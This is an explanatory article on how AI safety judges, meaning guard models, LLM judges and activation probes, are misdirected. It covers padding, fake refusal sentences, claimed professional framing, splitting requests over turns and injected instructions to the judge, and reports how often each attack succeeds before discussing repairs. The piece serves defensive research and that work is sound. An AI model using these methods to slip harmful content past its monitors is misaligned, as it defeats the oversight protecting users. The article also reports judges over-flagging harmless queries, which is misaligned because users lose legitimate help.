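# How AI safety judges are misdirected, and how to build ones that resist it

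## How a safety judge reaches a verdict

A safety judge is an AI system, or a component of one, that decides whether a text is harmful. Companies that run chatbots use one judge to screen users' messages and another to screen the chatbot's replies before users see them. Researchers also use judges to grade answers in safety tests, because a test can produce thousands of answers, more than people have time to read. When a judge passes a harmful answer in a deployed product, the answer reaches a user, and when this happens in a test, the tested model looks safer than it is.

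Ordinary texts can cause such mistakes by accident, but users can also cause them on purpose. Misdirection here means a change to a text, such as padding, a reassuring tone or a fictional frame, that makes a safety judge more likely to call it safe without changing how harmful it is. This can work because the judge computes its verdict from the whole text, including parts that have no bearing on harm.

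### What the judge receives

Some judges take only the user's prompt, some only the model's response, and some both. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for text and images, writes the input as x = (q, I, a), where q is the user's query, I an image and a the assistant's answer. The model can assess the query, the answer or the pair, always under a policy P, a list of rules that the operator supplies. It may label content "safe" if the policy does not cover the risk involved. A verdict of "harmful" therefore depends on a set of rules, whether or not those rules are stated.

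A judge that reads only the prompt can stop a bad exchange before it starts, but it has to decide without knowing how the model would reply. A judge that reads only the response doesn't see the question, which it may need to assess the answer. For example, "Yes, twice a day, with food" is good advice about one medicine and bad advice about another.

A judge that sees both the request and the response still needs to be told which one to assess. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) instructs its judge, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, to consider only the information the response supplies and to ignore the intent of the request. A refusal of a harmful request therefore counts as safe. In a separate check for needless refusals, the paper gives the judge at most the first 600 characters of the prompt and the first 1,000 of the response, so later text can't affect the verdict.

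Finally, a judge can receive two models' answers and pick the better one. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) does this for AlpacaEval, which tests general helpfulness rather than harm. It swaps the order of the two answers in half the cases because a judge may favour an answer for its position, a small example of how something irrelevant to quality can change a verdict.

### Three kinds of judge

A guard model is a separate model trained to label prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. In August 2026, the French company Mistral released Shieldstral, a guard model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its input has three fields: an instruction that sets the context and the strictness, a yes/no question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the document to judge (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026, *Shieldstral*). The output is a single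 token, "yes" or "no".

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers. It needs no special training because its prompt includes the grading rubric. Petri, an open-source tool for testing how models behave, uses such a judge. As Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains, one model (the auditor) plays the user and converses with the model under test for up to 30 turns. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions and writes a justification that cites particular messages. Anthropic created Petri and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

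An activation probe is a classifier that reads the internal states of the model it monitors. It is much smaller than a language model, sometimes little more than a list of weights. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on the internal states of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive because they cost little to run. Gemini already computes its internal states to answer a prompt, so the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. The researchers estimate that a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job.

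A guard model or an LLM judge processes the text itself from the beginning, while a probe depends on the representation of the text that the monitored model has formed.

### From text to verdict

When a guard model such as Shieldstral receives a message, software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each of which revises them. The revised vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. In the early layers, a token's vector represents little beyond the token itself. In later layers, it also carries information about the surrounding text, so the vector for "shot" can differ between a sentence about a camera and one about a gun.

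Attention is the step that moves information from one token to another. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the formula is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

For each token, the layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. Q, K and V are tables of these vectors, with one row per token.

- QKᵀ takes the dot product of each query with each key. A large result means that the two match well, roughly that the second token holds the sort of information the first one can use.
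- Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the products from growing with the length of the vectors. Without it, the next step would tend to put almost everything on a single token.
- Softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the row's total. The shares are the attention weights.
- Multiplying by V gives each token an average of the value vectors, weighted by those shares. The layer adds the result to the token's existing state.

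Suppose the last token of a message attends to four tokens with scaled scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The weights are then about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. With four more tokens that each score 0, the first weight falls from 0.61 to 0.46, even though the first token's score is still 2. The weights must sum to one, so each added token reduces the weights of the others.

A real model runs many of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel in each layer, with other processing in between. Shieldstral is a causal model, which means each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Only the last position can therefore draw on the entire text, so the model produces its answer from there.

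The answer starts as two numbers, z_yes and z_no, the raw scores (logits) of the tokens "yes" and "no". Calvi and colleagues turn them into one score:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The score, s, depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 2 in favour of "yes" gives s = 0.88, and a gap of zero gives 0.5. The judge then compares s with a threshold, τ, set at 0.5. If the question was whether the content promotes violence, any score above 0.5 counts as a violation. To hide a violation, misdirection has to bring the gap to zero or below, which takes only a small change when the text already scores near the threshold.

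The other two kinds of judge, probes and LLM judges, arrive at a threshold in different ways. The simplest probe in Kramár and colleagues takes the hidden state of every token at one layer in the middle of the model, multiplies each by the same learned weights to get a score per token, and averages the scores. Other pooling rules are possible, and the choice matters a great deal for long texts. An LLM judge usually writes its verdict as a label or a grade, which a program then extracts. Any threshold is set by the wording of the rubric or by how the researchers decide to treat a grade such as 6 out of 10.

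Some judges repeat the whole procedure as the text grows. Anthropic's output classifier, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), scores a reply again at each token, and the system cuts the reply off as soon as a score passes the threshold.

### Two ways to be wrong

The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that a judge passes. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. *When Do Model Internals Help?* settled the labels of 624 responses and checked an older grading rubric against them. The judge using that rubric passed 30 harmful responses (a false negative rate of 8.2%) and flagged 29 harmless ones (a false positive rate of 11.2%). Its overall accuracy of 90.5% doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

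Loosening a judge's threshold raises both the share of real cases it catches and its false positive rate, so neither number means much alone. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) fixed the false positive rate at 1% and measured what share of high-stakes conversations each judge caught. They counted any conversation that might lead to significant harm, which includes requests for medical advice as well as harmful requests. The best probe caught 43% of these and the best language model 55%. They conclude that neither is good enough to use alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, though a probe with a looser threshold might work well as a first filter.

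Harmful requests are rare, so even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a judge with a 1% false positive rate raises about 100 false alarms for every harmful request. To account for this, Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack when they chose their threshold. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* mentions one user affected by false alarms, a medical physicist who called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 unusable because the word "nuclear" comes up so often in his work.

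Error rates also depend heavily on which texts the judge is tested on. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, Kramár and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.3% on short everyday prompts and 14.09% on harmless security questions that superficially resemble attacks. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested judges on borderline cases. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 8 of 9 harmful responses but flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones, while the older and cheaper gpt-4o-mini flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. Nine responses are too few to establish a firm catch rate, but the false positive rates suggest that newer models have reduced false alarms on borderline cases without eliminating them.

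### Two senses of "attention"

People who discuss misdirection often conflate two meanings of "attention" when they say that added material draws the judge's attention away from the harm. The first is the computation described above, whose weights anyone with access to the model can print out. The second, looser meaning is how much a part of the input affects the verdict. One way to estimate this is to delete the part and measure how much the score changes.

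A token with a low attention weight can contribute more to the score than one with a high weight. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues test has its own attention mechanism, which computes a weight and a separate value for each token and multiplies them to get the token's contribution to the score. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 3 contributes 0.3, five times as much. A chart of the weights would make the second token look minor.

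The gap is even wider in a full transformer. Information can travel from a harmful word to an intermediate token in one layer and from there to the final position several layers later, so the final position may give the harmful word itself hardly any attention weight. Misdirection by definition changes how the parts of a text count towards the verdict, since the harmful content is the same but the judge now leans towards "safe". The attention weights may or may not change as well. A friendly preamble could take weight from the harmful passage, or it could leave that weight unchanged and add its own evidence for "safe".

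This sort of manipulation is sometimes called "cognitive", a word from human psychology, where misdirection refers to what a conjuror does to an audience. Applied to a judge, the word is an analogy and doesn't imply that the judge has a mind that wanders. "Attention-robust" is also a descriptive label, not a standard technical term. It uses "attention" in the loose sense and describes a judge that keeps its verdict on harmful content when the irrelevant material around that content changes.

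### The requirement and its limit

Write g(x) for the verdict that a judge gives on a text x, and let T be some change to the text. The requirement is that

g(T(x)) = g(x) whenever T changes only irrelevant material.

The definition of "irrelevant" shouldn't depend on the judge. If h(x) is whether a text x is actually harmful under the policy in force, then a change T is irrelevant for x when h(T(x)) = h(x).

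Adding an irrelevant sentence to a request, whether harmless or harmful, should not change a safety judge's verdict. For example, the harmless request "The key to the garden shed is lost. How do I get the padlock off?" should get the same verdict with or without the opening "I painted my kitchen yellow last week," because the kitchen has no bearing on the padlock.

The formula constrains the verdict but not the score. If irrelevant text lowers a harmful message's score from 0.93 to 0.61, a judge with a threshold of 0.5 still flags it. A smaller drop, from 0.55 to 0.48, changes the verdict. A test that counts only flipped verdicts will therefore miss some of the judge's sensitivity to irrelevant text. The requirement is also insufficient on its own, because a judge that flags everything satisfies it. A good judge must also have low error rates.

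Current LLM judges don't reliably ignore plainly irrelevant changes to the text they judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which presents an open-source library for stress-testing judges, reports preliminary results in which paraphrasing and minor formatting changes still affected them, and no configuration was reliable across all its tests.

A judge should still consider what surrounds the request, though. If the user replaces the sentence about the kitchen with "The shed is my neighbour's, and he has told me to stay out of it," the same question about the padlock becomes a request for help with a break-in. Here h changes, so the verdict should be free to change too. The setting can matter as much as the text. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) points out that the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform.

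Kramár and colleagues test for both mistakes. One of their datasets contains conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns. Another contains conversations that look similar but never become malicious, so a judge that read only the opening messages could not tell the two kinds apart. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, missed 13.51% of the malicious conversations and flagged 19.67% of the harmless ones.

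Cases are hard when the relevance of the context depends on whether it is true. A user's claim to be a locksmith would matter if it were true, but anyone can type it. The formula doesn't determine whether such a claim counts as irrelevant material, so whoever writes the policy has to decide how much weight to give an unverified claim.

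## The main kinds of misdirection

A user can try to misdirect a judge by claiming, without proof, to be a locksmith, by surrounding the request with pages of harmless text, by putting an apology in front of it, or by splitting it over several messages. These changes have little in common on the surface, but each exploits some property of the judge, and a defence has to act on that property. So it helps to sort misdirection by the property it exploits, which gives five kinds.

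### What each kind exploits

The crudest kind of misdirection is volume. The user surrounds the unchanged harmful passage with harmless text, so the passage makes up a smaller share of what the judge reads. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard models this way. On average, the models caught 76% of harmful texts of about 250 words but only 25% of those of about 32,000 words. General language models have the same weakness. When *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) added harmless sentences to a fixed number of harmful ones, the models identified fewer of the harmful ones.

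A probe that averages its token scores can miss harmful text when there is enough harmless text around it. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 4 each, harmless tokens score −0.5 each, and the probe flags any text that averages above zero. With 50 harmless tokens, the average is 1.75 and the probe flags the text, but with 500 the average drops to −0.09 and the text passes.

Adding false signs of safety to a harmful answer takes little extra text. The answer may open with an apology, cite a source or end with a polite offer of further help, while the harmful content stays the same word for word. This works on judges trained on examples in which such phrases nearly always came with a "safe" label, because those judges learned to treat the phrases as evidence of safety. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one widely used training set, all 10,651 refusals of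 harmful prompts had the label "unharmful". Guard models train on data of this sort, and LLM judges and probes can learn the same association if their training data contain it.

A user can make a harmful request seem more acceptable by claiming a purpose, role, authority or emotion. They might present the request as corporate security work, academic research or a personal emergency, but the answer would give away the same information. Any judge that reads the claim is vulnerable, because context sometimes does affect how harmful an answer is, and the judge can't check whether the claim is true. A judge that reads only the response doesn't see claims that appear only in the prompt.

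Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The guards let through 87.3% of the harmful prompts with a business framing and 73.8% of those with a research framing. On JailbreakBench, a public test set with mostly blunt requests, they let through between 7.8% and 24.4%, depending on the category. This gap can't all be attributed to the framing, because Young wrote the framed prompts for the study and didn't pair them with unframed versions of the same requests. One of the published examples is only a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guard that lets it through has arguably made no mistake.

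Judges can also give context too little weight. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their evaluations when the context or the definition of safety departed from their built-in standard. This is compatible with the finding that a professional framing can lower a score, because the framing may make a request look like harmless professional text from the training data without the judge having weighed the context.

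A user can also spread a harmful request over several parts of a document or several turns of a conversation, so that each part looks harmless on its own. In some versions the harmful content is also in code, or the answering model has to reassemble it. A judge that reads one part at a time, such as a screen that sees only the latest message, may classify every part correctly and still miss the harm. Reading the whole conversation solves that problem but doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash still missed harm in the tests by Kramár and colleagues.

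Finally, a text can contain instructions for the judge, such as a demand for a particular grade. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the rubric and the text as one sequence of tokens, and it learns only through training to follow the rubric but only assess the text. LLM judges are the most vulnerable because their usefulness as judges depends on following written instructions. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of up to 73.8% for an attack that searches for effective wording. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old models, were more robust, but attacks on them still succeeded in 25.3% to 45.7% of cases.

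Guard models have a narrower job, but many started out as chat models and can still answer a request instead of classifying it. In Young's tests, Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. A guard that does this produces harmful text itself. A probe can't follow an instruction because it only does arithmetic on a model's internal states, but the instruction may still change those states.

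| What misdirection exploits | What changes | What stays the same | Most vulnerable judges | Why it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of harmless text | The amount of text around the harmful passage | The passage | All three kinds, especially probes that average token scores | The passage's share of the input shrinks |
| False signs of safety | A phrase typical of safe answers appears | The harmful content | Guard models and LLM judges | The phrase went with "safe" labels in training |
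| Claimed purpose, role, authority or emotion | The apparent situation | What the answer would give away | Judges that read the claim | Context can matter, and the judge can't verify it |
| Harm spread over parts or turns | Where each piece stands | The combined request | Judges that read one part at a time | No single piece looks harmful |
| Instructions to the judge | Text that addresses the judge appears | The harmful content | LLM judges and some guard models | The rubric and the judged text arrive in one sequence |

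### Other ways to sort them

Published schemes divide the field differently. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) selected 45 of 863 works and sorted them mainly by the judge's role: target of an attack, instrument of an attack, defence or evaluator. All five kinds of misdirection would count as attacks on the judge. A security team can use this scheme to see where an LLM judge creates risk, but it doesn't separate padding from a false apology, which need different fixes.

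Other schemes draw on psychology and rhetoric. *CogBias* (2026) groups eleven categories of cognitive bias into four families. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives seven techniques, including flattery, pity and claims of expert approval, from Aristotle's three modes of persuasion (appeals to logic, emotion and credibility).

CCS-7, short for Cognitive Cybersecurity Suite, covers more of the ground. Aydin (2025), in *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, names seven weaknesses of language models and gives each a parallel in human behaviour. Five of them overlap with the kinds of misdirection:

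- In cognitive-load overflow, verbose or irrelevant material buries the key content, much as in dilution.
- In attention hijacking, emotional wording changes a model's recommendation although the facts are the same.
- In identity confusion, a model takes on a role that overrides its safety training.
- In context poisoning, biased information builds up over many turns and shifts the model's position.
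- In source interference, a model adopts false statements from the text in front of it.

The remaining two are authority hallucination, in which a model invents citations or credentials, and goal misalignment, in which it fails when aims conflict. Both concern a model's output rather than ways to mislead a judge. Despite its name, authority hallucination does not refer to a judge deferring to a false expert.

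### What the CCS-7 experiments found

Aydin ran 12,180 trials on seven chat models, including GPT-4.1-nano, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B. The trials compared neutral prompts, prompts that try to trigger a weakness, and the triggering prompts with a short guardrail in front. The guardrail was an instruction to think independently first and to verify important information, with wording adapted to each weakness. The measure of its effect is

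η = 1 − (rate with the guardrail) / (rate without it)

An η of 1 means the guardrail removed the weakness, 0 means it made no difference, and −1 means it doubled the rate.

| Weakness | What Aydin measured in the answers | η across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Identity confusion | How the model identified itself | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Cognitive-load overflow | Length, readability and share of actionable items | 0.32 to 0.76 |
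| Authority hallucination | Share of cited DOIs (the permanent codes of publications) that exist | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| Context poisoning | Drift in position over ten turns | 0.06 to 0.84 |
| Attention hijacking | Frequency of emotional words | −0.70 to 0.96 |
| Goal misalignment (three scenarios) | Distance from a preset target | −2.71 to 0.93 |
| Source interference | Share of planted false claims that the model repeated | −1.35 to 0.00 |

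The guardrail nearly eliminated identity confusion on every model. It barely reduced context poisoning except on Qwen3-32B, and it made source interference worse on six of the seven models. GPT-4.1-nano, for example, repeated 56.7% of the planted claims without the guardrail and 78.7% with it. Aydin hypothesizes that the guardrail told models to check facts against a context that contained the falsehoods, which they could not do properly. The experiments don't test that explanation.

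Some of Aydin's figures conflict. For source interference on Mistral Saba, the rate is given both as rising from 30.3% to 71.2%, which matches the η of −1.35, and as rising from 40% to 88%, which would make η −1.20. The abstract gives the worst increase as 135%, but Kimi K2's η of −2.71 in one goal-misalignment scenario is an increase of 271%. The positive values for overflow also don't account for a side effect of the guardrail, which increased irrelevant content in Llama 4 Scout's answers by 54.9% and in Mistral Saba's by 127.6%.

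Aydin later rescored the same trials in *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025), and some results changed considerably. The median η for authority hallucination fell from 0.58 to 0.00. The second paper counts only answers that supply a DOI, so a model probably no longer gets credit for supplying none. It also matches CCS-7 to the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks, and pairs overflow with "Unbounded Consumption". That category covers runaway use of computing resources, which is a different problem from a judge overlooking a harmful passage.

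The 12,180 trials cover only about two dozen topics, scenarios and prompts, each repeated 30 times per model and condition. Overflow and context poisoning had one topic each. More importantly, Aydin scored chat models' answers, not verdicts on harm, so an η of 0.67 for overflow doesn't predict how much better a guard model would do on a padded text. The finding that one style of guardrail can fix one weakness and worsen another, depending on the model, probably does apply to judges.

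### How far the human analogy goes

The psychological names are useful because they describe the text compactly and help researchers think of experiments. Hwang and colleagues added their seven techniques to wrong solutions of maths problems and asked 14 LLM judges to score the solutions from 0 to 5. All 14 gave some of the solutions higher scores when the techniques were added. The increases were small. The strongest technique, an appeal to the judge's own past verdicts, raised scores by 3.55% on average, counting only cases where the score rose. But the scores should not have risen at all, because the added text did not make the solutions more correct.

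There is also reason to expect AI judges to share some human biases. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, traces models' biases partly to human errors in their training text and partly to human raters, who pass on their own biases through feedback. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) mentions earlier work in which language models rated identical academic papers higher when the authors came from elite institutions. The models could have learned this from human reviewers who do the same.

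But the survey's third cause has no human counterpart. In most language models, each token can draw only on earlier tokens, which favours some positions over others regardless of the training data. *CogBias* likewise reserves one of its four families for artefacts of training. Its example is a model that chose the first option in 78% of opinion questions, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

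Effects named after human biases don't always push LLM judges in the direction the name suggests. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added false signs of authority to answers in *Safer or Luckier?*, about half of their 11 LLM safety judges reacted, and those marked the answers down. A bandwagon effect would raise a solution's score when the judge is told that most people agree with it, but in the maths experiment this claim lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six sets of problems, by 2.6% to 6.5%.

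If judges fail on long texts because of "overload", meaning there is too much to read, then added length should lower their catch rate whatever the text contains. Chen and colleagues tested this by filling the long texts with copies of the harmful passage instead of harmless material. Over the same range of lengths, the guards' catch rate fell from 85% to 68% with the copies, and from 76% to 25% with harmless padding. Length has some effect of its own, but most of the loss with harmless padding comes from the harmful passage's shrinking share of the text.

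Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, defends a stronger version of the overload account, in which irrelevant text exceeds a model's working memory. The evidence is preliminary. Two of the five models scored 0% on the reasoning questions even without distractions, so load could not lower their scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash started at 85% and did worse as the amount of irrelevant text increased, but dilution could also explain that decline. Adapala also warns against direct analogies between people and machines, and Aydin describes the parallels in CCS-7 as behavioural and makes no claim about shared mechanisms.

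Aydin's own data show why the distinction matters for defences. In a randomised trial with 151 people, a three-minute lesson in thinking first and verifying raised scores on security decisions from 57.4% to 65.3%. A guardrail built on the same two principles made most of the models repeat more false claims. The tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to choose a remedy for a judge just because it works on people. It is best to use the names only to describe what a text does, and to look for the cause through experiments on the judge itself.

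### Why the kinds combine

A guard model's verdict depends on the gap between two logits, and different kinds of misdirection can each narrow that gap. For example, a harmful text might have a gap of 2 in favour of "yes, harmful", which is a score of 0.88. If padding reduces the gap by 0.9, an apology by 0.7 and a claimed profession by 0.6, any one of them alone leaves the text well above the threshold. If the effects simply add up, all three together bring the gap to −0.2 and the score to 0.45, and the text passes.

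Techniques used together can have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. On one set of maths problems, Hwang and colleagues found that appealing to the judge's past verdicts raised the scores given by the judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, by 1.6%, and appealing to its supposed values raised them by 0.7%. Using both raised them by 6.3%. This was one of the strongest of the 21 possible pairs, so it isn't typical, but it shows that testing one technique at a time can understate the risk.

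Defences don't combine as readily, because each acts on one property of the judge. A filter for injected instructions looks for signs of a command, so it misses a false apology or a long harmless preamble. Judging a text in separate chunks counters dilution, since a harmful passage fills more of its chunk than of the whole text, but it can also split a request whose two halves are harmful only together. Retraining a judge not to treat an apology as proof of safety doesn't fix its inability to see the earlier turns of a conversation.

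The same defense can weaken one persuasion technique but not a closely related one. Hwang and colleagues told the same Qwen judge to ignore attempts at persuasion. The instruction weakened appeals to past verdicts and to pity, but not appeals to the judge's values or to the effort behind a solution. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make it easier to persuade, because the persuasive wording ended up in its reasoning.

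Layering several defences helps, but some attacks still get through. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that the search-based attack on LLM judges succeeded 67.5% of the time against content moderation alone and 42.1% against all the tested defences together.

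## Surface signs of safety that sway a judge

False signs of safety are the easiest of the five kinds of misdirection to test, because a researcher can add just one sentence to a harmful answer and check whether the judge's verdict changes.

### How a guard model learns a shortcut

Training rewards a guard model for using anything that predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with harm. When the guard learns to rely on a surface feature this way, researchers call it shortcut learning.

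Refusal phrases are a feature of this sort because of how developers make the training data. They need both harmless and harmful answers to harmful prompts. They often get the harmless ones from a model with safety training, which refuses, and the harmful ones from a model without it, which complies. Neither source is likely to produce an answer that refuses and then gives the harmful information anyway. Feng and colleagues counted the combinations in WildGuardMix, the training set of the guard model WildGuard, and in GR-Train, the training set of GuardReasoner:

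| Answer to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Complies, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |

A rule that labels every refusal harmless and everything else harmful would be right on 89% of these WildGuardMix examples and 93% of those in GR-Train, even though it cannot recognise harm.

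Once a shortcut works this well, little training signal remains to replace it, as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains. With the usual loss function, an example pushes the model's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. An undecided model has p = 0.5, so the push is 0.5. If the refusal phrase alone has already raised p to 0.99, the push is 0.01, a fiftieth as much, so the example does little to teach the model what harm looks like.

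The guard still has to learn something about harm, because it must separate the 2,294 harmless answers that comply from the 8,341 harmful ones. This is why it can score well on ordinary tests. But WildGuardMix has no example in which a refusal comes with harmful content, so a guard can label every refusal harmless without making an error on that part of the training data.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes the same problem in models trained to resist prompt injection. In their training data, attacks often contain certain trigger words and sit at the end of a tool's output, so the models learn the words and the position. They then miss attacks that avoid the usual words and reject harmless text that contains them.

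### Measuring the refusal shortcut

Feng and colleagues tested nine guard models from six families. They took answers that the test sets label as harmful and inserted a refusal sentence at the start, in the middle or at the end, always between existing sentences. They had three such sentences, which they derived from the most common refusals in WildGuardMix. Their main measure is the detection failure rate:

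DFR@3(s) = (1/|D|) Σ max I(x, p, s)

D is the set of harmful answers, and the sum runs over every answer x in it. p is one of the three refusal sentences, and s is the position where it is inserted. I(x, p, s) is 1 if the guard classifies x as harmful on its own but harmless once p is inserted at s, and 0 otherwise. Because we take the maximum over the three sentences, an answer counts as a failure if at least one of them flips the verdict. Suppose there are ten harmful answers. The first sentence flips the verdict on one of them, the second flips it on that answer and one other, and the third flips none, so DFR@3 is 2/10, or 20%.

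An answer that the guard already misses can't count as a flip. WildGuard-7B, for example, caught 67.38% of the 282 unmodified harmful answers in WildGuardTest. Its DFR@3 with the refusal sentence at the start was 37.72%, so adding it undid more than half of the guard's correct detections.

Any inserted sentence might affect a guard slightly, so the researchers repeated the test with three control sentences: an announcement of the requested information, a remark that the topic involves safety, and an unrelated fact. The table shows the results on WildGuardTest with the sentence at the start of the answer. The number in each guard's name is its size in billions of parameters.

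| Guard model | Training data | DFR@3, refusals | DFR@3, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | Undisclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | Undisclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Undisclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% |
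| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

WildGuard-7B clearly reacts to the refusal rather than to any extra sentence. The evidence is much weaker for LlamaGuard3-8B and Qwen3Guard-8B, where refusals caused only about two percentage points more failures than the controls.

The effect on WildGuard-7B also grew as the inserted text became a more complete refusal. An apology alone flipped the verdict on 7.12% of the harmful answers, and an apology followed by a full refusal flipped it on 37.72%. A fragment that mentioned the request without refusing it flipped none. A reaction to single keywords doesn't easily explain this pattern.

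When the researchers added three more sentences to the original three, GuardReasoner-1B's failure rate rose from 21.71% to 28.11%, so DFR@3 understates how often a persistent user could make that guard fail by trying other wordings. WildGuard-7B's rate barely changed, because the first two sentences had already triggered nearly all its failures.

Guards fail wherever the refusal is placed in the answer, but the failure rate depends on the position. Averaged over the seven guards not trained on Aegis2 data, the failure rate on WildGuardTest was 16.39% with the refusal at the start, 7.66% in the middle and 12.17% at the end. On the Aegis2 test set, the end was the worst position, with an average failure rate of 25.34%, and WildGuard-7B failed on 59.39% of the harmful answers. The reported controls cover only insertions at the start of WildGuardTest answers, so some of the failures in the other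 conditions may come from inserting any sentence, not specifically a refusal.

In the three model families with two sizes, the smaller guard's failure rate was between 6 and 7.5 points higher on average, with exceptions at particular positions. Operators often choose a small guard to save money, since it has to read every message, but this may make it easier to mislead in this way.

### How far the training data explain it

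The guards trained on the two unbalanced datasets have some of the highest failure rates, and the two trained on Aegis2 data have the lowest. Aegis2's developers added 5,200 synthetic safe answers that do more than refuse, such as by explaining the potential harm, offering different help or steering the conversation elsewhere. Since these answers are all safe, they don't supply the missing combination of a refusal and harmful content. But they weaken the crude rule, because more answers without a standard refusal are now harmless, and the guard must use other features to distinguish them from the harmful ones.

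This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the guards differ in base model and size as well as data. Some also write out their reasoning before the verdict, and some also predict whether the answer is a refusal. Both Aegis2 guards are larger than the 1B and 0.6B models that did badly in other families. Among the 8B models, the Aegis2 guard's 5.57% is close to LlamaGuard3's 6.38% and Qwen3Guard's 6.03%, and only GuardReasoner stands out.

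The sentences also put WildGuard-7B at a disadvantage because they come from the most common refusals in its training set. Two less typical wordings flipped 14.95% and 7.12% of the answers, far below its worst result of 37.72%. A cleaner experiment would train the same base model twice, once on the existing data and once with harmful answers that contain refusals, with everything else fixed. Training on matched pairs of this kind is also a possible defence.

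### Suppressing the shortcut inside the guard

Feng and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by intervening in the guards themselves. They looked for the internal components that carry the shortcut and switched them off. The candidates were attention heads and the neurons of the MLP layers, which process each token's state separately between the attention steps. The method, sparse complementary masking, has four steps:

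1. The researchers collect up to 300 training examples in which inserting a refusal flips the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless. They add 75 real refusals and 75 answers that comply, to preserve the guard's normal behaviour.
2. They freeze the guard's weights and attach a gate to every attention head and MLP neuron. A gate multiplies the component's output by 1, which keeps it, or by 0, which removes it.
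3. They train the gates on two complementary versions of the guard. One contains only the components whose gates are 1, and it learns to reproduce correct outputs. The other contains only the remaining components, and it learns to reproduce the mistaken ones.
4. They permanently set the weights of the second group to zero. The repaired guard needs no extra computation when it runs.

If M is the set of gates, the training minimises

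L = 10 · L_correct(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 · L_sparse

The first term measures the error of the version that will be kept, and the second measures how badly the other version reproduces the shortcut. The third term penalises the number of components in that other version, so that the repair removes as few as possible.

A gate that jumps between 0 and 1 gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Each gate therefore has an adjustable number, t. The gate is 1 if the sigmoid σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, but the gradient calculation uses the smooth value σ(t) instead.

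GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so comparing its output with and without a refusal would mix the shortcut's effect with other differences in the reasoning. The researchers instead compared two refusals inserted into the same answer, one that flipped the verdict and one that didn't.

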